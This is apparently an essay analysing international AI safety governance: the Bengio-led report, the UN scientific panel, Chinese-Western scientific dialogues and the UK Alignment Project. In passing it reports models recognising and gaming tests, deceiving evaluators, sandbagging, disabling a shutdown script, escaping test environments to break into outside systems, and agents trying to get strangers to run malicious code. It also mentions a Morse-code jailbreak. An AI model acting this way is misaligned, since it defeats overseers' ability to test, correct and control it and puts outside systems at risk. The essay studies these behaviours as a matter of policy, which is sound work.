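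The rules do not require the secretariat to publish the advisers' comments. Outsiders can compare the wording of the editions, but they may not be able to find out who asked for a change or why Bengio made it.

### What the Report added on testing

The interim version of the report warned that AI capabilities were difficult to estimate and that every method of assessing risk had limits. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues went further and listed the growing difficulty of reliable testing before release among the main developments since the first edition. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

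The 2026 edition also described an "evaluation gap" between test scores and real-world performance. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* gives two of the causes. Some models' training data included the test questions, and some tests cover only a narrow set of tasks.

Between the two editions, the team published two shorter Key Updates. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. The number of companies with a framework for managing risk more than doubled during 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but how well the frameworks worked in practice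 was uncertain. The frameworks depend partly on testing, so if a company promises to add protections once a test reveals a danger, and the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, that test will not trigger the protections.

Tests with unclear results can still be useful. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Adding safeguards at that point is safer than waiting for proof of danger.

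Testers such as Apollo Research, not Bengio's team, discovered that models recognise tests. The Report made the problem easier for governments to act on, especially those with no testing institute, because its advisers came from China, India and Kenya as well as Britain. It also made one kind of false assurance harder to give. If a British minister claimed that a model was safe because it had passed its tests, an opponent could quote a report that Britain had commissioned.

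Narayan, the British AI minister, used the launch of the 2026 edition to promote trust in AI. The press release that quoted him, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), also described current risk management methods as "fallible". The findings would give readers good reason to trust the scientists more, but not necessarily the AI.

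### The American withdrawal

The United States took part at first. Its nominee for the interim version, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with nominating the panel for the first full edition. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as a panel member.

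The 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, or been withdrawing from international arrangements in general, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization around the same time.

The 2026 edition names nominees from 29 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The July 2025 list had the same 29 countries and the United States. The Report's publicity refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which makes the absence of the United States easy to miss.

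The American withdrawal probably did little harm to the science. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon helped write the 2026 edition, and the big American AI companies reviewed it. The withdrawal matters more for public assurance. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so acceptance of the findings by those two governments would matter most. China has stayed, and two professors at Tsinghua University served as senior advisers.

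### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses, and may publish shorter briefs on particular issues. It presents the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member state. Like Bengio's team, the panel reviews existing research and does not tell governments what to do.

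More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Secretary-General António Guterres explained that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He proposed 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appointed them for three years. No country may have more than two members. Members serve as individuals and must disclose any conflicts of interest. In March 2026 they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. UN officials provide support but do not direct the scientific work or approve the findings.

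The United States let the General Assembly create the panel by consensus, but six months later it voted against the appointment of the panel's members. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that two of the 40 members are nevertheless American, the most any country can have. The United States also sent officials to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

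The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also found that companies carry out many safety assessments of their own technology, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the newest models themselves, according to The Standard's account of the panel's findings, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A government without this expertise cannot check a company's safety claims before repeating them to the public. The panel's report could help such a government ask better questions, though it could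 not settle whether a particular model is safe.

The panel makes no policy recommendations. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, describes this as a way to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. But according to UNRIC's summary, the panel found that the world needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards, which most governments would take as advice.

### Two reports with one chair

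The Report and the UN panel overlap considerably. Both examine how well developers can test and control AI. Bengio leads the Report and co-leads the panel, and Amandeep Gill, who represented the UN on the Report's advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. To reduce the duplication, Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered.

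Two groups that are led by the same person and draw on much of the same research are likely to share some errors, as are institutes that use the same test. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the UN panel for presenting a consensus when it was supposed to document disagreement as well. The panel acknowledged disagreement only by noting that "no member endorses every point". The article also criticizes the panel for relying heavily on evidence from AI developers, such as benchmark scores, while warning that developers assess their own systems.

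The first criticism seems fair. Forty experts from different fields must have disagreed about something important, and readers would learn more from knowing what it was. The second is harder to address, because companies produce much of the literature on the newest models and reviewers have to use what exists. The panel could at least mark the figures that nobody outside the company has checked.

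### How far the climate comparison holds

People often compare both efforts with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that experience with climate change and other global problems shows that a shared scientific understanding is a valuable first step towards joint action. They also thought the British-led report had achieved a lot quickly, but with a narrow scope and a limited set of participants.

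The IPCC gets much of its authority from having government delegates approve its main summaries line by line, which neither AI group does. The process is slow and lets delegates weaken the wording, but a government cannot easily disown text that its own delegates accepted. Bengio's team and the UN panel gave up that advantage for speed and independence. The United States could therefore withdraw its support for the Report in 2026 without having to explain why it had changed its mind about any sentence in it.

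Consensus can also make scientists too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow much faster, because nobody could yet model that well. In 2013, with better models of the ice, the IPCC raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres. The 2007 report stated the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have underestimated the risk.

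The UN panel may have a similar problem. Ressa told reporters that the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule keeps out weak claims from both alarmed and relaxed scientists, but it also keeps out the newest results, which few people have had time to check. Because AI systems improve every few months, leaving them out will probably make the technology look less capable than it is.

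AI also changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, whereas Bengio's team takes about one year, which is still slow for AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If progress continued at that rate, agents would be able to complete tasks three times as long by the time the next edition appeared. The schedule can also slip. The first full edition was due by the end of 2024 but came out on 29 January 2025.

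Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, accept this criticism. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that they created the Key Updates because one report a year could not capture the pace of change. The UN panel's shorter briefs could serve the same purpose.

Updates shorten the delay but don't remove it. The first Key Update came about nine months after the edition it updated. It could also draw only on information that had already been made available, and companies often know about a new ability months before anyone else. Less than a month after the UN panel's report came out, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had tried to get strangers to run malicious code. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. Governments will have to get news about a particular model from the institutes and companies that test it. A yearly assessment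 is better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether testing in general is becoming more or less reliable.

### Signs that governments use the assessments

A government uses a report, rather than just mentioning it, when the report changes a decision the government makes, such as whether to put one of the report's definitions into law or pay for research on a gap the report identified.

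Mentions of the reports are common. Australia's industry department, for example, summarises the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on its website and names the Australian expert on the advisory panel. This is weak evidence of influence, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The organisers of the February 2026 summit in India and the Global Dialogue in July presented the reports to officials, but this does not show that anyone changed a policy. The American speech in Geneva about adoption and growth suggests that at least one government had settled its position before it arrived.

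The Report's effects on research are also hard to determine. The writers collect scattered findings and point out where evidence is missing, which could save other scientists weeks of reading and help funders choose projects. But the work takes up the time of more than 100 experts, some of whom would otherwise be doing safety research. One visible link between the Report and research is the people who have worked on both. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists Bengio among the planners of an international research agenda, and a writing coordinator for the agenda, Sören Mindermann, came from the Report's team.

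Researchers could test for a larger effect by checking whether governments later spent more on subjects where the January 2025 edition identified gaps than on comparable subjects it did not mention. Funding calls that quote the Report would be further evidence, though officials sometimes add a citation to a plan they have already made.

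## Unofficial dialogues and agreed research priorities

Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call "track two", bring together experts from different countries who don't speak for their governments. Many of the scientists involved in Bengio's Report and the UN panel use these talks to recommend what governments should do, which neither the Report nor the panel does. Participants can be franker than diplomats and suggest ideas that no minister has approved, but they can't commit anyone to acting on them.

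### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have met in one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), since October 2023. Bengio convened the first meeting, near Oxford, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the group met again in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, and planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

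Most signatories of the statements are academics, but some work at companies that build AI. The chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Others have ties to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three of the four statements, and two staff members of a research institute under China's industry ministry signed the latest. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials.

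The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, hosted the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute and the Shanghai meeting with two Chinese research institutes. IDAIS names these hosts but doesn't say who paid for the meetings. Knowing who funded them would help outsiders judge how independent the talks are.

The scientists' first statement, in 2023, recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, independent audits, and clear "red lines" that AI must not cross. It also asked for at least a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety. In Beijing they set out what the red lines should rule out, which according to IDAIS included AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial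 Intelligence* (2024) relied on national laws and international cooperation to enforce the lines.

In Venice, the scientists considered how to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross them. An international body could later set standards for checking this, and countries could refuse market access to anyone who didn't comply, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also wanted agreements on handling emergencies. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for independent research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim without having to trust whoever makes it.

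By the time of the Shanghai meeting, researchers had published examples of models deceiving people and resisting control. The scientists asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They also asked for more research on systems that are safe by design, and repeated their call for red lines, which they now wanted to be "verifiable".

Developers may already have crossed one of the red lines agreed in Beijing. A ban on systems that can carry out cyberattacks would probably have prohibited the two OpenAI models that took control of AISI's simulated research network.

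### The Singapore Consensus

It is easier to agree on research priorities than on bans. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight academics drafted the document based on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. They sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds of comments. Six of the eight had already signed an IDAIS statement.

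The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and people from several government institutes. They took part as individuals, so their contributions did not commit their employers to anything.

The 2025 agenda had three of the four research areas in the 2026 edition, and counted societal resilience as part of control. Each area has unsolved problems:

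- In risk assessment, researchers need cheaper ways to find rare or hidden abilities. One model consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.
- In development, researchers want safeguards that are harder to remove. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and a few dozen steps of training on harmful examples can often undo its safeguards.
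- In control, one problem is how to build tools into chips that show who is running what, where and on how large a scale, while keeping the chips efficient.

Song and colleagues argue that competitors could share some of this work out of self-interest, because a serious accident anywhere could hurt all of them. For example, a company that discovers its new model could help criminals around the world might want to warn other developers so they can prepare.

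But Song and colleagues also say that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. This is a big exception, because testers often need such methods to find out how dangerous a model is. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes a more modest case for sharing. The 2025 agenda described work that developers would find it in their interest to share widely, whereas the 2026 agenda describes work with "minimal downside risks", which companies may still not bother to share.

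The 2025 agenda covered so much of the field that funders could learn what the problems were more easily than they could decide which to fund first. The 2026 edition is more useful for setting priorities because it identifies urgent work on particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside staff from the big American companies.

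### What happened to the requests

The best evidence that a dialogue changed a policy would be an official saying so. The next best would be an idea in the policy that officials were unlikely to have found elsewhere. Most of the follow-through on these requests doesn't meet either standard.

Governments came closest to adopting red lines at the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. Ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies promised to set their own. Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, was the only Chinese company among them. This may be a sign of the dialogue's influence, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own thresholds in 2023.

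In September 2025 hundreds of public figures, including former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which suggests that governments had not yet agreed on any. Experts also disagreed about what the lines should cover. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting that considered children's safety, autonomous weapons and control of critical infrastructure, among other subjects. The proposals had notable support but not full consensus. In 2026 the Singapore agenda still listed defining clear red lines for loss of control as an unsolved research problem.

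The request for verification research is easier to trace. Seven months after Venice, the first Singapore agenda included chip monitoring. The 2026 edition adds the more ambitious goal of hardware that would let companies or even states prove they were keeping a promise without revealing secrets. But this mostly shows the same people repeating their ideas in another document. It would be more impressive if a government or company that had not attended the meetings started paying for the work.

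In 2023, the scientists asked funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Some might do so, but the field as a whole is unlikely to have come close, because investment in making AI more capable is still outpacing investment in safety, according to the 2026 agenda.

China has taken some steps towards the mandatory safety measures that the scientists called for in Shanghai. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. But its rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, before the first dialogue, so the dialogues did not give Chinese officials the idea of regulating AI.

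The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September 2026 to hold official talks on AI, and the United States proposed a channel for communicating about incidents. The proposed channel resembles the emergency planning the scientists had wanted in Venice, but the serious incidents that summer gave both governments a more pressing reason to talk.

### Ideas from the dialogues in China's safety framework

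China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, a new version of its guidance on AI risks, on 14 September 2026. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that its progress might outrun human control. The framework also describes models that deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. Its examples include models that escaped from test environments and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

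The scientists' 2024 list from Beijing included both self-improvement and deception, and their ideas could plausibly have reached the regulators through the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, and China Daily reports that one of the laboratory's researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary on the previous version of the framework for the Chinese internet regulator's website.

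There is better evidence that both sides were reading the same papers and news. TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports. One, a model that disabled a shutdown script, closely resembles an experiment that the American non-profit Palisade Research publicised in 2025. Another, the escape from testing, resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Chinese officials could have learned about both without meeting a foreign scientist.

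Chinese experts were also raising these concerns at home. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of self-improving AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announces the release of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, lists Chinese research bodies among the drafters. It links the framework series to a governance initiative that China launched in October 2023, the same month as the first dialogue.

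The dialogues may still have had some influence. The first version of the framework came out six months after the Beijing meeting and, according to Outlook India, already warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power. A distinctive proposal that appeared in the scientists' statements before the framework would be better evidence of influence. The closest match in the 2026 version is a call for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This slightly resembles red lines, but studying principles is a much smaller commitment than banning something.

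If Chinese regulators did learn mainly from published reports, openness still helped, because they could respond to failures in American models without waiting to be invited to a meeting. But the framework is then only weak evidence that the meetings were valuable.

The framework also shows that the two countries can use the same words for different things. The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, in OhmyNews, points out that TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off AI supplies as a safety risk. American officials, who restrict sales of advanced chips to China, are unlikely to agree.

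### The Pugwash meetings and Soviet arms policy

The scientists in Beijing claimed that scientific and government cooperation during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The usual example of the scientists' part in this is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together scientists from both sides to discuss nuclear weapons. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

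Supporters say Pugwash helped change Soviet policy on missile defence. American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that defences against nuclear missiles would lead the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when the American defence secretary put it to him in 1967. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between scientists contributed to the change.

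Sceptics can point to other reasons for the Soviet Union to want a treaty. Its defence system around Moscow had serious technical limits, and the United States had begun building a system of its own. A treaty would save the Soviet Union from an expensive race that it might lose. The Soviet government also controlled which scientists could travel, so the delegates may have been better at delivering official views than at bringing back new ones, although a government may be more willing to listen to people it has chosen.

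The same is true of the Chinese participants in the AI dialogues. The signatories from the industry ministry's research institute are under some government influence, but they may be able to bring a proposal to officials. The Pugwash case therefore makes it plausible that such talks can influence policy, although it doesn't establish how much the Pugwash talks did.

### Are the talks cheap or propaganda?

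A scientist gives up very little by signing a statement, and a government can use the talks to look responsible while carrying on as before. On 15 September 2026, the day after the new Chinese framework came out, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American researchers' warnings, and he cited the framework when describing China's efforts (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

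The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework is only guidance. It recommends that developers check safety during training but gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to keep watching. Zhao also said Beijing might distrust American proposals because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had combined a call to slow AI development with measures to preserve America's lead, including blocking chip sales to China.

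People who take part in the talks tend to be more optimistic. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI and signed the Shanghai statement, told Outlook India that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines. This is weak evidence, because officials are usually polite to distinguished visitors and their enthusiasm doesn't commit them to anything.

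MIRI is an American institute whose head contributed to the first Singapore agenda. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats statements by Chinese leaders as a reason for hope. In one, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". A leader could say this sincerely or to make a good impression. The statement would be more convincing if China accepted a check it would rather avoid, such as letting foreign experts test an unreleased model.

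The frameworks are harder to dismiss as propaganda. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the previous version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The new version also gives practical instructions, in more detail than a government that only wanted good publicity would need. According to OhmyNews, it advises companies to give each AI agent its own identity, require human approval for risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they stop using it.

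Guidance can also have consequences without being law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could use the framework to judge companies, and that companies following it could earn more trust from users. But a company's claim to follow the framework would justify trust only if someone independent checked it.

Neither the dialogues nor the Singapore agenda provides a way to check whether the danger from AI is under control. People who hear that Chinese and Western scientists agree about the danger have more reason to take it seriously, but no more reason to believe that anyone is controlling it. The talks are still probably worth holding, because they take only a few days of the scientists' time and would justify that time by influencing even an occasional decision. They could do harm if a government presented attending them as a substitute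 for testing models or making rules.

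## Safety research paid for by several countries

Scientists can agree on research priorities in a few days, but the research then needs funding. Economists would expect governments to underfund it because safety knowledge is largely a public good. Once researchers publish a way to make AI systems safer, every country can use it, including those that contributed nothing. A government that pays for the research therefore bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit.

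Suppose a piece of research costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two countries. Neither will pay for it alone, because it would lose 0.4. If they split the cost, each pays 0.5 and ends up 0.1 better off. Each would do better if the other paid for everything, so a sensible deal makes each country's payment conditional on the other's.

The case for joint funding is strongest for basic safety research that helps many countries a little and that nobody can easily profit from. A country that values a project at more than it costs will pay for it without help, and a company will pay for research that makes its own product easier to sell.

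### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research around the world. It started with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. The backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and several foundations and investors.

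OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The Government of Canada (2025) promised a million Canadian dollars, or about 2%. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits for experiments most academics could not afford. The British announcements give no amounts for most of the other partners, so readers can't tell how much of the money came from taxpayers and how much from companies.

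More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from researchers in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's researchers spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that these researchers could not sit on the final assessment panel because they might favour proposals they had worked on. Most grants were between £50,000 and £1 million. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was about £450,000.

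Some of the money is reserved for research in the country that provides it. Canada's contribution was "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research", according to Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that it went to four Canadian projects, which each received 165,000 Canadian dollars for the first year. A government may find it easier to justify paying when the jobs and training stay at home, but the restriction meant that Canada's money could not fund a proposal from another country, even if it was the best one remaining.

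### The first results

One of the first results, reported in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), was discouraging. The paper studied a method in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before teaching it to act as an assistant. Developers hope the model will absorb the underlying principles and apply them in situations that its later training did not cover.

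The researchers invented a task in which a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. They gave one model documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. But when they repeated the training with just 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%.

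When asked, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so someone who judged the models by talking to them would have missed the difference.

The method did help somewhat with rules that the later training never demonstrated. The largest model followed these rules 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% for a version that had read unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues concluded that the public evidence does not show that the method can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they acknowledged that companies may be using different versions privately.

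Another paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), closely matches a project that AISI had announced among the winners. It uses economic theory to study an AI that might hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If the right action is θ and the AI takes action a, its human designer loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. She doesn't know how capable the AI is or how biased it is, meaning how far its aims differ from hers. The paper shows that if more capable AIs are also less biased, she can set rules that work as well as if she had known both. This result is encouraging, but many people who worry about AI fear the opposite, that the most capable systems will also be the most biased.

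Researchers elsewhere could use this work immediately, as the public-good argument predicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which Australia's industry department helped fund, cited it the same month.

These papers appeared in September 2026, more than 13 months after UK AISI invited applications. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the wait may have been administrative, since AISI had promised in *How to apply* to make decisions by 19 November 2025 but did not announce the winners until February 2026. Still, AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so it is too early to judge most of them.

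It is also unclear whether the fund will continue. In February the British government said a second round would open in the summer. By mid-August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician or economist has less reason to move into safety research for a single grant than for a field with steady funding.

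### Would the research have happened anyway?

A joint fund speeds up research only if it pays for work that would otherwise happen later or not at all. In a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five selection criteria cover relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, but not whether the work would happen without the funding.

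At least one of the winning teams had begun its research before AISI announced the grants. AISI gave a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. Part of their project tests a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), apparently by Silverstein and colleagues, came out in January, a month before the announcement, and lists other funders. The grant may still let the team run larger experiments sooner.

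The case that a contribution funded additional research is stronger for money that arrived late. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already examined. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. Canada's contribution is harder to credit to cooperation, because the Canadian research programme that received it was already supporting 12 other safety projects and might have spent the money on similar ones anyway.

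AISI could learn more about how much its grants mattered by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down. The grants probably mattered a lot if most of those applicants dropped their projects, and little if most found other money and did the same research.

The fund is large compared with philanthropic spending on alignment but small compared with some national programmes. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million (about $20 million) exceeded that, though researchers would spend it over a longer period. But ARIA, a British government research agency, had already committed £59 million to its own safety programme. That is more than twice the joint fund's £27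 million, so a single government can raise this much on its own.

A comparison with company spending would be more useful, but companies say little about what they spend. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety, without giving a figure. A company that employed 100 safety researchers at £400,000 each, including their computing, would spend £40 million a year. If the leading companies each spend a similar amount, the fund adds only a little to the total. It could still matter for research that companies neglect. OpenAI says outside researchers are well placed to explore theories that don't fit any company's plans, while companies have the advantage in work that needs their newest models.

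### ITER and a CERN for AI

ITER, the fusion project that Bucknall and colleagues describe as nine years late, shows how joint funding can slow research down. Its members, the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, are building an experimental reactor in southern France. They contribute mostly by making parts instead of paying cash, because each wants its own industry to learn the technology. One late or faulty part can hold up the rest of the reactor. Factories in Europe and South Korea made different sections of the vacuum vessel, and engineers had to repair some that did not fit precisely enough to weld.

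The members must also agree unanimously on some of the biggest decisions, so a manager who wants to move work from a slow supplier to a faster one in another country may have to wait while governments renegotiate who pays for what.

Cooperation does not explain the whole delay. The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion project, also opened years late, so machines of this kind are hard to build on time even when one government is in charge.

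The Alignment Project avoids both of these problems. If the Stanford team falls behind, a team in Toronto can carry on, because neither needs the other's results. Each funder can score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms, so the partners don't have to agree on every grant. Canada's insistence on funding Canadians is a mild version of ITER's national shares, but it affects who gets the money, not whether other projects can proceed. The drawback of separate grants is that nobody has to make the results fit together, so 60 good papers may not produce a working safeguard.

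Some people want a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested one in 2017. Later proposals have ranged from a European research centre to a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI.

CERN is a better model than ITER for an international AI laboratory. Its member states pay mainly in cash, in proportion to the size of their economies, and can settle many questions by majority vote. An AI laboratory funded and run this way could train large models itself and study them without a company's permission, which recipients of a £450,000 grant cannot do.

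A joint AI laboratory would take much longer to set up than a grant fund. Governments would have to choose a site, hire staff, buy chips and agree on who could use the models. CERN's Large Hadron Collider started up about 14 years after the member states approved it. An AI laboratory would be simpler to build, but even a three-year delay would be long in a field where companies release new models every few months. Governments could get some of the benefit sooner by buying computing time together and letting grant holders use it.

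### Companies paying for research on their own products

Narayan, the British AI minister, has presented the Alignment Project, like Bengio's Report, as a way to build public trust. Paying for research is some evidence that a government takes a problem seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved it. The first results could reduce confidence, since Baines and colleagues found weaknesses in a method that some hoped would make models reliable.

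One objection is that companies are helping to pay for research on their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from findings that made their models look safe, and researchers who hope for another grant might avoid criticising them. Some of the fund's expert advisers also have ties to organisations that have a stake in its work. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants.

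OpenAI replies that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage and uses an assessment panel independent of the staff who helped applicants. Researchers own what they produce, and their payments depend on reaching agreed milestones, which is better than paying them for welcome results.

These safeguards leave some gaps. A funder allowed to use its own criteria could, in principle, favour research that suits its interests. AISI also decides on limits to publication case by case, and it told applicants to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. A public rule that no funder can block or delay a paper would be more reassuring, as would a list of who funded each project.

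The paper by Baines and colleagues is a good sign, because it questions a method on which both OpenAI and Anthropic have published. But one critical paper cannot show that company money never affects what researchers study. If the fund had refused OpenAI's share, it might have supported about 12 fewer projects.

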